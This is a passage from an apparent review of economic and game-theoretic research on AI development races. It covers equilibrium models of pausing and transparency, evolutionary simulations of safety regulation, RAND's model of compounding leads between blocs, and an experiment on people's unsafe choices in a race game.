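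At that trust level, however, two rational firms meet in fewer than 1 percent of races, and in all the others at least one firm never stops. The illustration proves that the effect exists but gives no sense of how much it matters. A milder example is more informative. Suppose that a firm's profits grow by 5 percent a year with its own progress and shrink by 2 percent with its rival's, the hazard is 6 percent, the discount rate is 5 percent and trust is 80 percent. The same formulas give these results for two rational firms:

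| Average detection delay | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| More than 9.4 years | They stop together, or race forever |
| 8.1 to 9.4 years | They race forever |
| One year | They race forever with a probability of at most 3.9% |
| One month | They race forever with a probability of at most 2.7% |

In this model, faster detection does harm only within a narrow range of very long delays. A regulator choosing between yearly and monthly reports would be far outside that range, but would gain little from monthly ones. Doubt about whether the rival will stop is a much bigger problem. If each firm has an 80 percent chance of being willing to stop, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one of the two never does, and disaster is then certain however good the monitoring is.

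### Slowing down and speeding up again

Real developers can pause and resume. Fudenberg and Koh note that their ceiling disappears if firms can do this, because the threat to resume could sustain a longer race or an earlier stop. Their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, lets each firm choose any speed from zero to full at every moment. It also adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, which advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Neither firm is in danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both face a hazard, which continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

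A firm's profit grows at the rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at the rate *β* with its rival's, so when both firms advance at full speed, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. Suppose this net growth is 4 percent a year, safety advances at half speed, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Two firms that start level on the threshold can keep pace with it or race at full speed. Pacing gives profit growth of 2 percent a year without danger, while racing gives 4 percent but exposes all future profits to the hazard. Both firms are therefore better off if they both pace than if they both race, provided the hazard is above 2 percent a year. With a discount rate of 6 percent and a hazard of 3 percent, pacing is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02) = 25 for each unit of current profit, and racing is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.04 + 0.03) = 20.

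This comparison shows which joint outcome the firms prefer, but not whether either outcome is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh first consider strategies that depend only on the current levels of capability and safety, and find three regions.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races sets the pace of the frontier itself, so it can secure at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does.
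- If the hazard is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not. A leader would now gain by slowing to the speed of safety for a while, even against a rival that never slows down.

The lower cutoff equals the 2 percent from the payoff comparison, but the upper cutoff depends only on *α*. If *α* is 10 percent and *β* is 6 percent, the upper cutoff is 5 percent. If *α* rises to 30 percent and *β* to 26 percent, net growth is still 4 percent, but the upper cutoff is 15 percent. Fiercer rivalry thus widens the range of hazards at which firms can remain in a race that both would like to leave. When the hazard varies with the distance above safety, the cutoffs apply to an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

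In one example from the middle region, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the rival then keeps racing, compared with 0.3448 if the leader races from the start. If the rival is playing the pacing strategy, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do.

Firms following the pacing strategy don't always pause. If two level firms are already above the threshold, they give up growth by waiting, while the hazard continues. With *α* at 10 percent, *β* at 6 percent and a hazard of 3 percent, they wait only if safety needs less than about five years to catch up. With a hazard of 5 percent, they would wait up to about ten years. If safety is further behind, they keep racing, so a pause is easier to sustain if it starts early.

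Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety moves at three quarters of full speed, one falls from 2 to 1 percent and the other from 5 to 2.5 percent. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does a lower discount rate when the hazard grows with the distance above safety.

### All equilibria, including those with threats and promises

Firms may also react to the whole history of the race, for example by punishing an old breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if, at every point on the path, both prefer it to racing from then on. They sustain it by threatening to race forever after any departure from pacing. The proof covers a broad class of profit functions, so the result doesn't depend on exponential growth.

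Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every such equilibrium. Each firm can guarantee itself the payoff from racing. It can guarantee itself more by pausing when its rival would rather wait for safety than run ahead, because the rival protects both firms when it protects its own profits. They work backwards from there, using each improved guarantee to derive a better one. In equilibrium, the probability of disaster can't be so high that average profits fall below the final guarantee.

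The limit applies only if safe development moves at more than half of full speed and the discount rate is above *α*. The example with *α* at 10 percent meets neither condition. A companion result, that firms race in every equilibrium when the hazard is low, also requires heavy discounting. In the example, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 34 percent a year.

Cooperation between firms may not make development safe, either. When the hazard lies between the two cutoffs and *α* exceeds the discount rate plus the hazard, the firms can take turns developing beyond the safety threshold in an equilibrium that both prefer to pacing. The example with a 3 percent hazard meets these conditions. The equilibrium requires that profits can grow exponentially without limit, which was apparently assumed to keep the model tractable, but it still suggests that firms able to enforce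 an agreement might choose a dangerous one.

### Capabilities that rivals can't see

In the last part of the paper, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before they become public and start to affect profits and risk. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead in secret.

Pacing is impossible if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, however short the delay, and possible if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, however long the delay. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, pacing is possible only up to a maximum delay. The table gives this maximum for the half-speed example with a discount rate of 6 percent and a constant hazard.

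| Hazard | *α* = 10%, *β* = 6% | *α* = 30%, *β* = 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pacing impossible | Pacing impossible |
| 2.5% | 4.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 3% | 9.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 4% | 23 years | 3.4 years |
| 6% | Any delay | 6.5 years |

In the last column, a delay of six months raises the hazard needed for pacing from 2 percent to only about 2.3 percent. But when *α* is 100 percent and *β* is 96 percent, the limit on the delay at a hazard of 3 percent is less than six months. The value of openness therefore depends heavily on how much a lead is worth, which Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate. They suggest that evaluators working inside companies, which Amodei has also proposed, could shorten the delay. Monitoring can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every delay.

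### The laggard's gamble

In both of these papers, the danger comes from developing the technology, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), it comes from deploying it. Two states gradually learn about a technology with military or political uses. In every period, each state sees how much both states know and either deploys the technology or waits. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it knows more, a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without danger and is certain to succeed.

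Each state's payoff is 0 for winning, −*e* for losing and −1 for a disaster, where *e* is enmity. Suppose that a laggard will certainly lose if it waits. Its early version has a 39 percent chance of winning, an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly, in which case the rival wins. Waiting gives the laggard −*e* and deploying gives it −0.11 − 0.5*e*, so it deploys if enmity is above 0.22. A lower chance of winning raises this threshold. If the early version had only a 1 percent chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, the laggard would deploy only at an enmity above 0.92.

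Catching up makes the same state more careful, because it can then use an equally powerful version that it understands better. It also gives the state more reason to deploy something. Suppose the better-understood version has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 49 percent chance of winning. Two states that are level, each with even odds if they wait, will deploy it if enmity is above 0.04. In this simplified case, a laggard that catches up adds danger when enmity is between 0.04 and 0.22, because it would otherwise have waited. When enmity is higher, catching up reduces the chance that its deployment causes a disaster from 11 percent to 1 percent.

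Stafford and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in the full model, where a laggard may also hope to catch up, provided the better-understood version of the technology is safe enough and some other conditions are met. A close race is more dangerous than an unequal one when enmity is moderate, but safer when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. This differs from the one-shot models with public information, in which the temptation to cut safety is always strongest when the race is close. In those models, a state that has fallen behind can concede, but it doesn't have the option of waiting until it learns how to deploy the technology more safely.

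Safety research can also backfire. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it at once. If the chance is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which both wait and, if they draw level, use only the weaker version. In this model, lowering the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall risk from about 4 to about 17 percent, though a much larger improvement would lower it again. In *Racing to Ruin*, a lower hazard likewise let firms go further. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, however, faster progress of the safety threshold encourages restraint, because firms that keep pace with the threshold can then grow faster without danger. The effect of safety research may therefore depend on whether it reduces the danger of reckless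 choices or increases the rewards of careful ones.

When there are several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, so their figures describe a best case. They also checked versions in which a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it, no level of knowledge is completely safe, or more than two states compete. The main patterns still appeared, although the evidence for this is largely from numerical examples.

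### What a pause and transparency mean in each model

| | *Racing to Ruin* | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | *Safety Not Guaranteed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | When to stop | How fast to develop at every moment | Whether to deploy, and which version |
| Reversible? | No | Yes | Waiting is, but a deployment can end the race |
| Source of danger | Further development | Capabilities ahead of safety | Versions that the state doesn't fully understand |
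| What rivals may not see | That a firm has stopped | Capabilities not yet deployed | Nothing |

The differences between Fudenberg and Koh's two papers can't be attributed to reversibility alone, because the later one also adds a moving safety threshold and lets danger persist during a pause. A cleaner test would let firms resume in the earlier model and change nothing else. They describe this as ongoing work.

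The models currently support different kinds of pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, a halt removes the danger at once, but only if it is permanent and both firms join it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a pause gives safety research time to progress, so it fails if that research stops too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states that delay deployment keep learning, which makes later deployment safer, so a ban on all research would remove their main reason to wait. A proposal for a pause therefore needs to specify which activities stop and which continue.

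Transparency is just as ambiguous. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, it means seeing what a rival has done, which generally makes restraint easier to sustain, except in the narrow case where trust is in doubt. Stafford and colleagues discuss openness that also spreads knowledge, which they expect to calm two hostile states by making them equals. But they warn that it could make a harmless laggard capable. An inspection scheme that disclosed a system's capabilities but not how to build it would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of that danger.

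### Two players, rational choice and a known hazard

All three papers focus on two players. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more than two, and Stafford and colleagues give examples with three, but *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers only pairs. With many firms, it may be harder to tell who broke an agreement and to punish one firm without endangering the rest.

The players also calculate perfectly, except for the firm in *Racing to Ruin* that never stops, which is an extreme case. A more ordinary developer might misread a rival's slowdown as a technical failure, or promise to stop and then find a reason for one more training run.

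The assumption that everyone knows the hazard is probably the most fragile. If both firms in the market-share example believe the hazard is 0.005*t* when it is really 0.01*t*, their ceiling moves from 10 years to 20, and the true risk of disaster at the ceiling rises from 39 to 86 percent.

Disagreement about the hazard would also undermine the argument for the ceiling, because the better-informed firm could no longer end the race by stopping, however quickly its rival noticed. If one firm knows the true hazard and stops in year 10, a rival that believes the hazard is the lower value will see the stop and continue alone until about year 13.4, by which time the true risk is 59 percent.

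## Simulations and parameter sweeps

Proofs about AI races cover convenient cases, such as two firms and a hazard that everyone knows. When a model has ten uncertain inputs, or a hundred developers that learn from one another, it usually can't be solved with algebra. Researchers then run the model on a computer many times with different numbers. This can show where a result holds and where it fails, but it doesn't prove the result in general.

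### One input at a time, or all at once

The simplest test changes one input and holds the rest fixed. Gan fitted the strength of competition to an assumed racing speed, then varied his other inputs one at a time. The fit fails if the takeoff period is short, if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having a capable model in use rather than from training the next one. But when Gan shortened the takeoff period and left competition at its original strength, developers raced even faster. A short takeoff period therefore undermines the assumption that developers use exactly half their computing power for research, but not the finding that competition speeds them up.

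Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations. Suppose a race ends in disaster only if rivalry is fierce and inspections are slow. A modeller who starts with mild rivalry and fast inspections, and changes only one of them in each run, will never see a disaster.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis, often called the Sobol method, avoids this problem. The modeller draws all the inputs at random thousands of times, records how much the outcome varies, and divides that variation among the inputs. One measure of an input's influence is the share of the uncertainty that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned its true value. *SSRCA* (2025) uses another measure, the total-effect index, for agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. This index is the share of the uncertainty that would remain if the modeller learned every input except that one.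 In the example, learning about rivalry alone removes a third of the uncertainty, but rivalry's total effect is two thirds because it also affects the outcome in combination with inspections.

Such analysis takes many runs. According to *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025), researchers often skip it or do only part of it when their models require a lot of computation. One study of COVID-19 transmission varied only two to four of its model's 14 parameters and still needed more than 10,000 simulations.

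Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the idea to AI progress, modelling whether AI that does AI research could keep speeding up its own development with no extra chips or staff. This intelligence explosion happens in 49 percent of the random draws. Learning how fast AI's efficiency (the research it produces per unit of computing power) improves would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty. Learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24 percent, and the remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress lead to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

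The 49 percent is a share of draws from one model, not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers. A shortage of computing power for training or experiments might stop an explosion, but no draw includes that possibility.

### A race among imitators

The evolutionary race model of Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, has become the basis for a whole family of simulations. Two developers race through *W* rounds of work towards a large prize *B*. In each round they also share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a developer's income per round is:

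| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −*c* + *b*/2 = 1 | −*c* + *b*/(*s* + 1) = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

An unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize, and developers that finish together split it. A developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The setback affects only that developer.

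Suppose the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000 and *p* is 60 percent. Averaged over the rounds, the payoffs including the prize are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 61 | 30.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the developers imitate one another instead of working out their best choice. They belong to a population, usually of 100, and race against one another repeatedly. From time to time one developer compares its average payoff *f*₁ with another's, *f*₂, and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁))), where *β* measures how strongly success attracts imitators. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, safe developers have average payoffs of 25.8 and unsafe ones 45.9. With *β* at 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one switches 88 percent of the time.

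In a large population, imitation favours whichever strategy earns more when the population is evenly split. When the prize is so large that income during the race hardly matters, imitation favours safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent. An all-safe population earns more than an all-unsafe one once *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 percent.

With the values in the table, mutual safety is an equilibrium once *p* exceeds about 67 percent, but mutual carelessness remains one until *p* reaches 99 percent. Between those values, equilibrium analysis alone can't determine which outcome to expect. The imitation rule can, because it favours carelessness up to 78 percent and safety above that.

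### Where regulation helps or harms

Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race helps only when *p* is between 33 and 78 percent. In that range, developers cut corners even though all of them would earn more if none did. Above 78 percent, they act safely without regulation. Below 33 percent, they cut corners, and a rule that stopped them would reduce their earnings.

In a short race, inspections that cost an unsafe developer its income for a round make almost no difference, because the prize is worth so much more. A penalty that put the prize at risk would work. When *p* is 60 percent, a 44 percent chance of disqualification would be enough to make imitation favour safety.

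When the prize is very distant, the income from each round matters most, and the advice can reverse. If inspectors catch unsafe work half the time and customers then reject the product for that round, imitation favours safety at any *p*. But when *p* is below 33 percent, developers would earn more if all were unsafe, so Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races.

Without inspections, that recommendation depends on a detail of the payoffs. The model includes a conditional strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. Against an unsafe rival, it is unsafe in every round but the first, yet the payoff formula gives it no risk of a setback, perhaps because it finishes just behind. Imitation then favours the conditional strategy over the unsafe one once *p* exceeds 25 percent. If the conditional strategy ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold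 would be 50 percent, which is also where universal safety becomes more profitable, so there would be no case for encouraging risk.

The model also measures social welfare by the developers' average payoff. This measure leaves out customers and bystanders, so in a finding that unsafe work is "better for everyone", "everyone" refers only to the developers in the race.

### What the sweeps left fixed

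Han and colleagues varied the speed advantage, the risk, the length of the race, the chance of detection and the strength of imitation, and found the same zones each time. All those runs used the same rules for who gets the prize and how to count it. The table shows how changing one of those rules affects the two thresholds in a short race with a very large prize and *s* = 1.5.

| Rule | Universal carelessness pays more if *p* is below | Imitation favours carelessness if *p* is below |
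|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33% | 78% |
| Total payoff counts, not payoff per round | 0% | 67% |
| A surviving rival takes a failed winner's prize | 58% | 59% |
| A setback also destroys both developers' outside stakes | 14% | 54% |

The original model averages payoffs over the rounds played. Two unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so the same prize adds 50 percent more to their average payoff. Averaging makes sense if a developer can go straight on to another equally valuable race. If there is only one such prize, total payoff is the better measure, and using it eliminates the zone where regulation does harm.

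In the original model, nobody gets the prize if an unsafe winner suffers a setback. If the surviving rival can instead finish and collect the prize, and setbacks are independent, the zone where regulation helps shrinks to almost nothing. The size of that zone therefore depends on whether competitors can still win after one company fails. They probably could if the failure were a flawed product, but not if it were a disaster that led governments to close the whole industry.

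The last row covers shared disasters. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also removes some or all of the safe rival's payoff, and the thresholds for a short race didn't change. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one has only 0.6 per round to lose, so the thresholds were very unlikely to change in this test. Both thresholds fall substantially if each developer also has something outside the race worth as much per round as the whole prize, and any setback destroys it for both.

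### Unequal networks

In the 2019 model, every developer may race against every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with networks in which developers race against and copy only their neighbours. The results barely changed on a square grid where each developer has four neighbours, or when each has eight.

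Unsafe work became much less common across most of the dilemma zone in scale-free networks, where most developers have a few links and a few hubs have very many. This is probably because neighbours copy a successful hub. A safe hub ends up among safe rivals and shares many prizes, while an unsafe hub ends up among unsafe rivals and earns less.

This result depends on adding up a developer's payoffs from all its races, which gives hubs higher total payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the outcome was close to that on the grid. The benefit therefore comes from unequal earnings as much as from unequal connections. The benefit would apply to a company that profits from competing in many markets, but not to one whose resources are spread thinly across them.

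They also made some developers always choose safety, starting with the best connected. In short races, a small group of these well-connected developers greatly reduced unsafe work. In long races, just one in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to make everybody safe, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks. This supports concentrating regulation on the most influential companies, provided that others imitate them.

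### Rewards and penalties

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets safe developers influence their rivals' speed. A punisher slows an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, and loses some speed of its own. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival and also loses some speed. The three zones remained, and adding the conditional strategy changed nothing in a short race.

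Penalties reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone even when they were inefficient. If a punisher gives up as much speed as it takes from an unsafe rival, and that loss is enough to stop the rival completely, neither finishes the race. Imitation then favours punishers throughout the dilemma zone, because they can still win prizes when they race each other.

Rewards work only if they speed up the receiver more than they slow the giver. With *s* at 1.5, the threshold at which imitation favours a rewarder over an unsafe developer falls from 78 to 44 percent when the reward slows the giver by 1.5 units and speeds up the receiver by 3. Rewarders help safety spread but stay rare, because a safe developer that accepts help without giving any does better.

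When the risk is low, efficient penalties also suppress unsafe work that would have paid off for the developers, while rewards don't. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is known to be high. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes that developers choose whether to pledge safety and face sanctions only if they break the pledge. Both proposals address the harm from over-regulation, but in a short race that harm disappears when developers care about total payoff. For a single race to transformative AI, the worry about over-regulation therefore has much weaker support than the case for penalties.

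### Which conclusions carried over

The advice to have fewer developers still holds when the model uses imitation. With five developers in each race, the dilemma zone runs from 33 to 94 percent instead of ending at 78 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer that wins. The results support slowing down only modestly, since a rule that cut the speed advantage of unsafe work from 1.5 to 1.1 would lower the upper threshold from 78 to 70 percent. The model doesn't include hidden capabilities, so it can't be used to test advice on secrecy.

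Imitation is hard to reconcile with a race for transformative AI. Developers can copy a successful strategy only after somebody has succeeded with it, and the simulations let a hundred or more developers do this over many races. That could describe competition in many separate markets, such as translation or medical imaging. But only a few companies compete at the frontier, and nobody will be able to rerun the final race using what they learned from it.

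Newer work changes some of these features. The game in *Humans Are More Diverse* keeps the four round payoffs but hides the number of rounds from the players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits an evolutionary model with an additional strategy to people's choices. A review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), points out that existing models still focus mostly on winner-takes-all races. Several advanced AI systems might coexist instead, and users might abandon a developer after a scandal.

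### RAND's model of competing blocs

Race models usually take the value of winning as given. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, examines whether an early lead would last. In its model, two blocs, each an alliance or a single country, have AI that can do any work a person can. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in how good their technology is, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

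The gaps affect one another. Better technology encourages deployment, deployment provides experience that improves the technology, and higher income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile the follower copies and catches up. If hardware is plentiful, the technology and deployment gaps change at these rates once the initial head start has faded:

- technology gap: *λ*₁ × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap
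- deployment gap: *ρ* × technology gap + *λ*₂ × deployment gap

Here *β* is the strength of learning from deployment, not of imitation. A negative *λ* means that a gap tends to close by itself. At −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years. A positive *λ*₁ means that a lead in technology tends to grow by itself, as it might if AI did most AI research. Even when both *λ*s are negative, the gaps grow if *βρ* is larger than *λ*₁*λ*₂. If both *λ*s are −0.2 and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, for example, *βρ* is 0.81 and *λ*₁*λ*₂ is 0.04, so the gaps grow.

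Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations over 20 years, drawing each quantity at random from a wide range. The main ones were:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *λ*₁, for technology | −0.30 to 0.50 | Ageing of past research; estimates of automated AI research |
| *λ*₂, for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
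| Effect of income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current spending up to wartime mobilisation |
| *β* and *ρ* | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |
| AI's productivity relative to a person's | 1 to 16 times | Longer hours and speculative gains in efficiency |

The blocs converged in about 21 percent of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the gap was growing but still small after 20 years, with the leader about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start hardly affected how often the blocs converged, but it made hundredfold gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with such a gap from 46 to 62 percent.

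These shares depend heavily on the range for *λ*₁, because five eighths of that range is positive and a positive value guarantees divergence in this model. The upper limit of 0.50 assumes that automation would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.1. With every other range unchanged, the blocs would then converge in about 42 percent of runs, twice the current share.

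In a rough version of the variance calculation, learning whether *λ*₁ is positive would resolve about half of the uncertainty about a hundredfold gap. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive *λ*₁, and 1,942 of those produced a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 of the other 1,500 or so.

Whether technology is self-reinforcing also determines what the follower can do. Sytsma simulated a follower that takes a package of strong measures against the leader's technology, hardware and deployment once the leader is five times as rich. This prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Taking measures earlier generally helped more than making them stronger.

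Sytsma checked that the patterns hold with other thresholds for an extreme gap and other values for capital's share of income and for depreciation. These checks vary the numbers but keep the same equations. Sytsma also identifies a structural change that would matter more. If the follower caught up faster as the gap widened, fewer runs would diverge, and gaps that now grow without limit would level off, though possibly at a very high level. The model also leaves out trade between the blocs and political responses such as new alliances. Sytsma stresses that the results aren't forecasts and that neither dominance nor convergence is inevitable.

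Since the model assumes that AI stays under control, it contains no disaster risk and can't show whether racing is safe. It is relevant to the other race models because their results depend on how bad it is to lose. If leads compound, losing is worse even without a disaster, which raises enmity and makes a pause harder for a leader to accept. If leads fade, a bloc that slows down can recover. More simulations won't settle whether leads compound or fade, but data on how quickly followers have been closing the gap with the best AI systems would help.

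## Experiments with people and language models

Every race model needs a rule for how developers choose, such as taking the option with the highest payoff or copying competitors that earn more. An experiment in which people play the game for money tests only that rule, not the payoffs, which the experimenter supplies. *Implementing theoretical models in the laboratory* (Sugden and Sitzia, 2011) concludes from two case studies that such experiments test the general theories used in a model, not the model's claims about its real-world subject.

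### A race for a two-pound prize

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which pairs of people played companies in a technological race. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. The round payoffs came from the 2019 evolutionary model, which Han co-wrote. When one player chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the safe player earned 0.6 points and the unsafe player 2.4, the lowest and highest payoffs in a round.

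The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ends with a probability of 0.2, so it should last nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. With a 60 percent maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40 percent chance of a setback. The loser keeps its round payoffs and faces no risk of a setback.

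Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. Each point was worth 2 pence, so the prize was worth £2. After each round, both players could see each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

### What the theory predicts

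The table gives a player's expected points if each player always makes the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, mutual safety and mutual carelessness are both equilibria.

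If players can change their choices during the race, always choosing Safe is no longer an equilibrium. A player whose rival always chooses Safe can win by half a step by making a single unsafe choice in the first round. Because the risk depends on the share of unsafe rounds, the chance of a setback is only about 12 percent, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. The unsafe choice raises the player's expected payoff from 59 points to about 97.

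Fernández Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With these four strategies, players in equilibrium are unsafe throughout when the maximum risk is 10 or 60 percent. At 90 percent, in the only equilibrium, both players start safe and then copy. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race. That player earns 16.6 points on average without ever risking a setback, compared with 6.8 for a player that is unsafe from the start. When imitation is strong, the evolutionary model predicts nearly the same behavior, with unsafe choices in 99 percent of rounds at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest.

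### How people played

People didn't behave this way. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no sign of a difference.

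They had also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would influence how often they chose Unsafe. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice barely predicted how the person played. In a later analysis of the same data, the correlation was −0.015.

The difference between the lowest risk and the other two is weak evidence that people respond to risk at all. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent treatment after seeing the first results, and they ran the three treatments at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of participants at the lowest risk, 23 percent at the middle risk and 43 percent at the highest. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference could easily be due to chance.

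The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next choice. In the main analysis, a player who has just chosen Safe, and who would choose Unsafe next half the time if the rival had also been safe, does so about 65 percent of the time if the rival was unsafe. In another analysis, which accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of unsafe play, the rate rises only to about 57 percent, and the evidence for any effect is borderline. Part of the association may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs, such as how their race began.

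If people do respond to each other this way, that supports the models in which one developer's restraint encourages its rival's. Openness would also have a drawback, because players can copy recklessness they see as easily as care. The experiment can't show whether developers should hide their capabilities, since all the participants saw everything.

### Does falling behind make people less careful?

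The effect in the paper's title is harder to estimate. The table shows what the main analysis implies for a player who is one step behind and who would choose Unsafe half the time if the players were level.

| Previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step behind |
|---|---|
| Both were safe | 57% |
| Only the rival was unsafe | 52% |
| Only the player was unsafe | 46% |
| Both were unsafe | 45% |

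Falling behind goes with more unsafe play mainly after a round in which both players were safe. If the player was unsafe in the previous round, falling behind goes with less unsafe play. Even the 57 percent is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice of the race. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their registered predictions had failed, and they describe this analysis as exploratory.

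A player's position also depends partly on earlier choices. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who prefer Unsafe tend to get ahead, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of position from the effect of this preference. It would also use the main advantage of a laboratory, which is that the experimenter can control who is ahead.

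The payoffs may also explain why laggards were reckless. A player who expects to lose gains 1.4 points a round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and faces no setback. Such a player may have given up on catching up and just be collecting the extra points. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard that gambles risks a disaster for itself as well as for its rival. The experiment would test that paper's prediction better if losers could also suffer setbacks.

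### Four strategies and a lot of noise

With the same four strategies, the evolutionary model can be made to fit people's choices, reproducing the higher rate of unsafe play at the lowest risk level and the small difference between the other two risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han take this as evidence that reactions to rivals keep unsafe play going.

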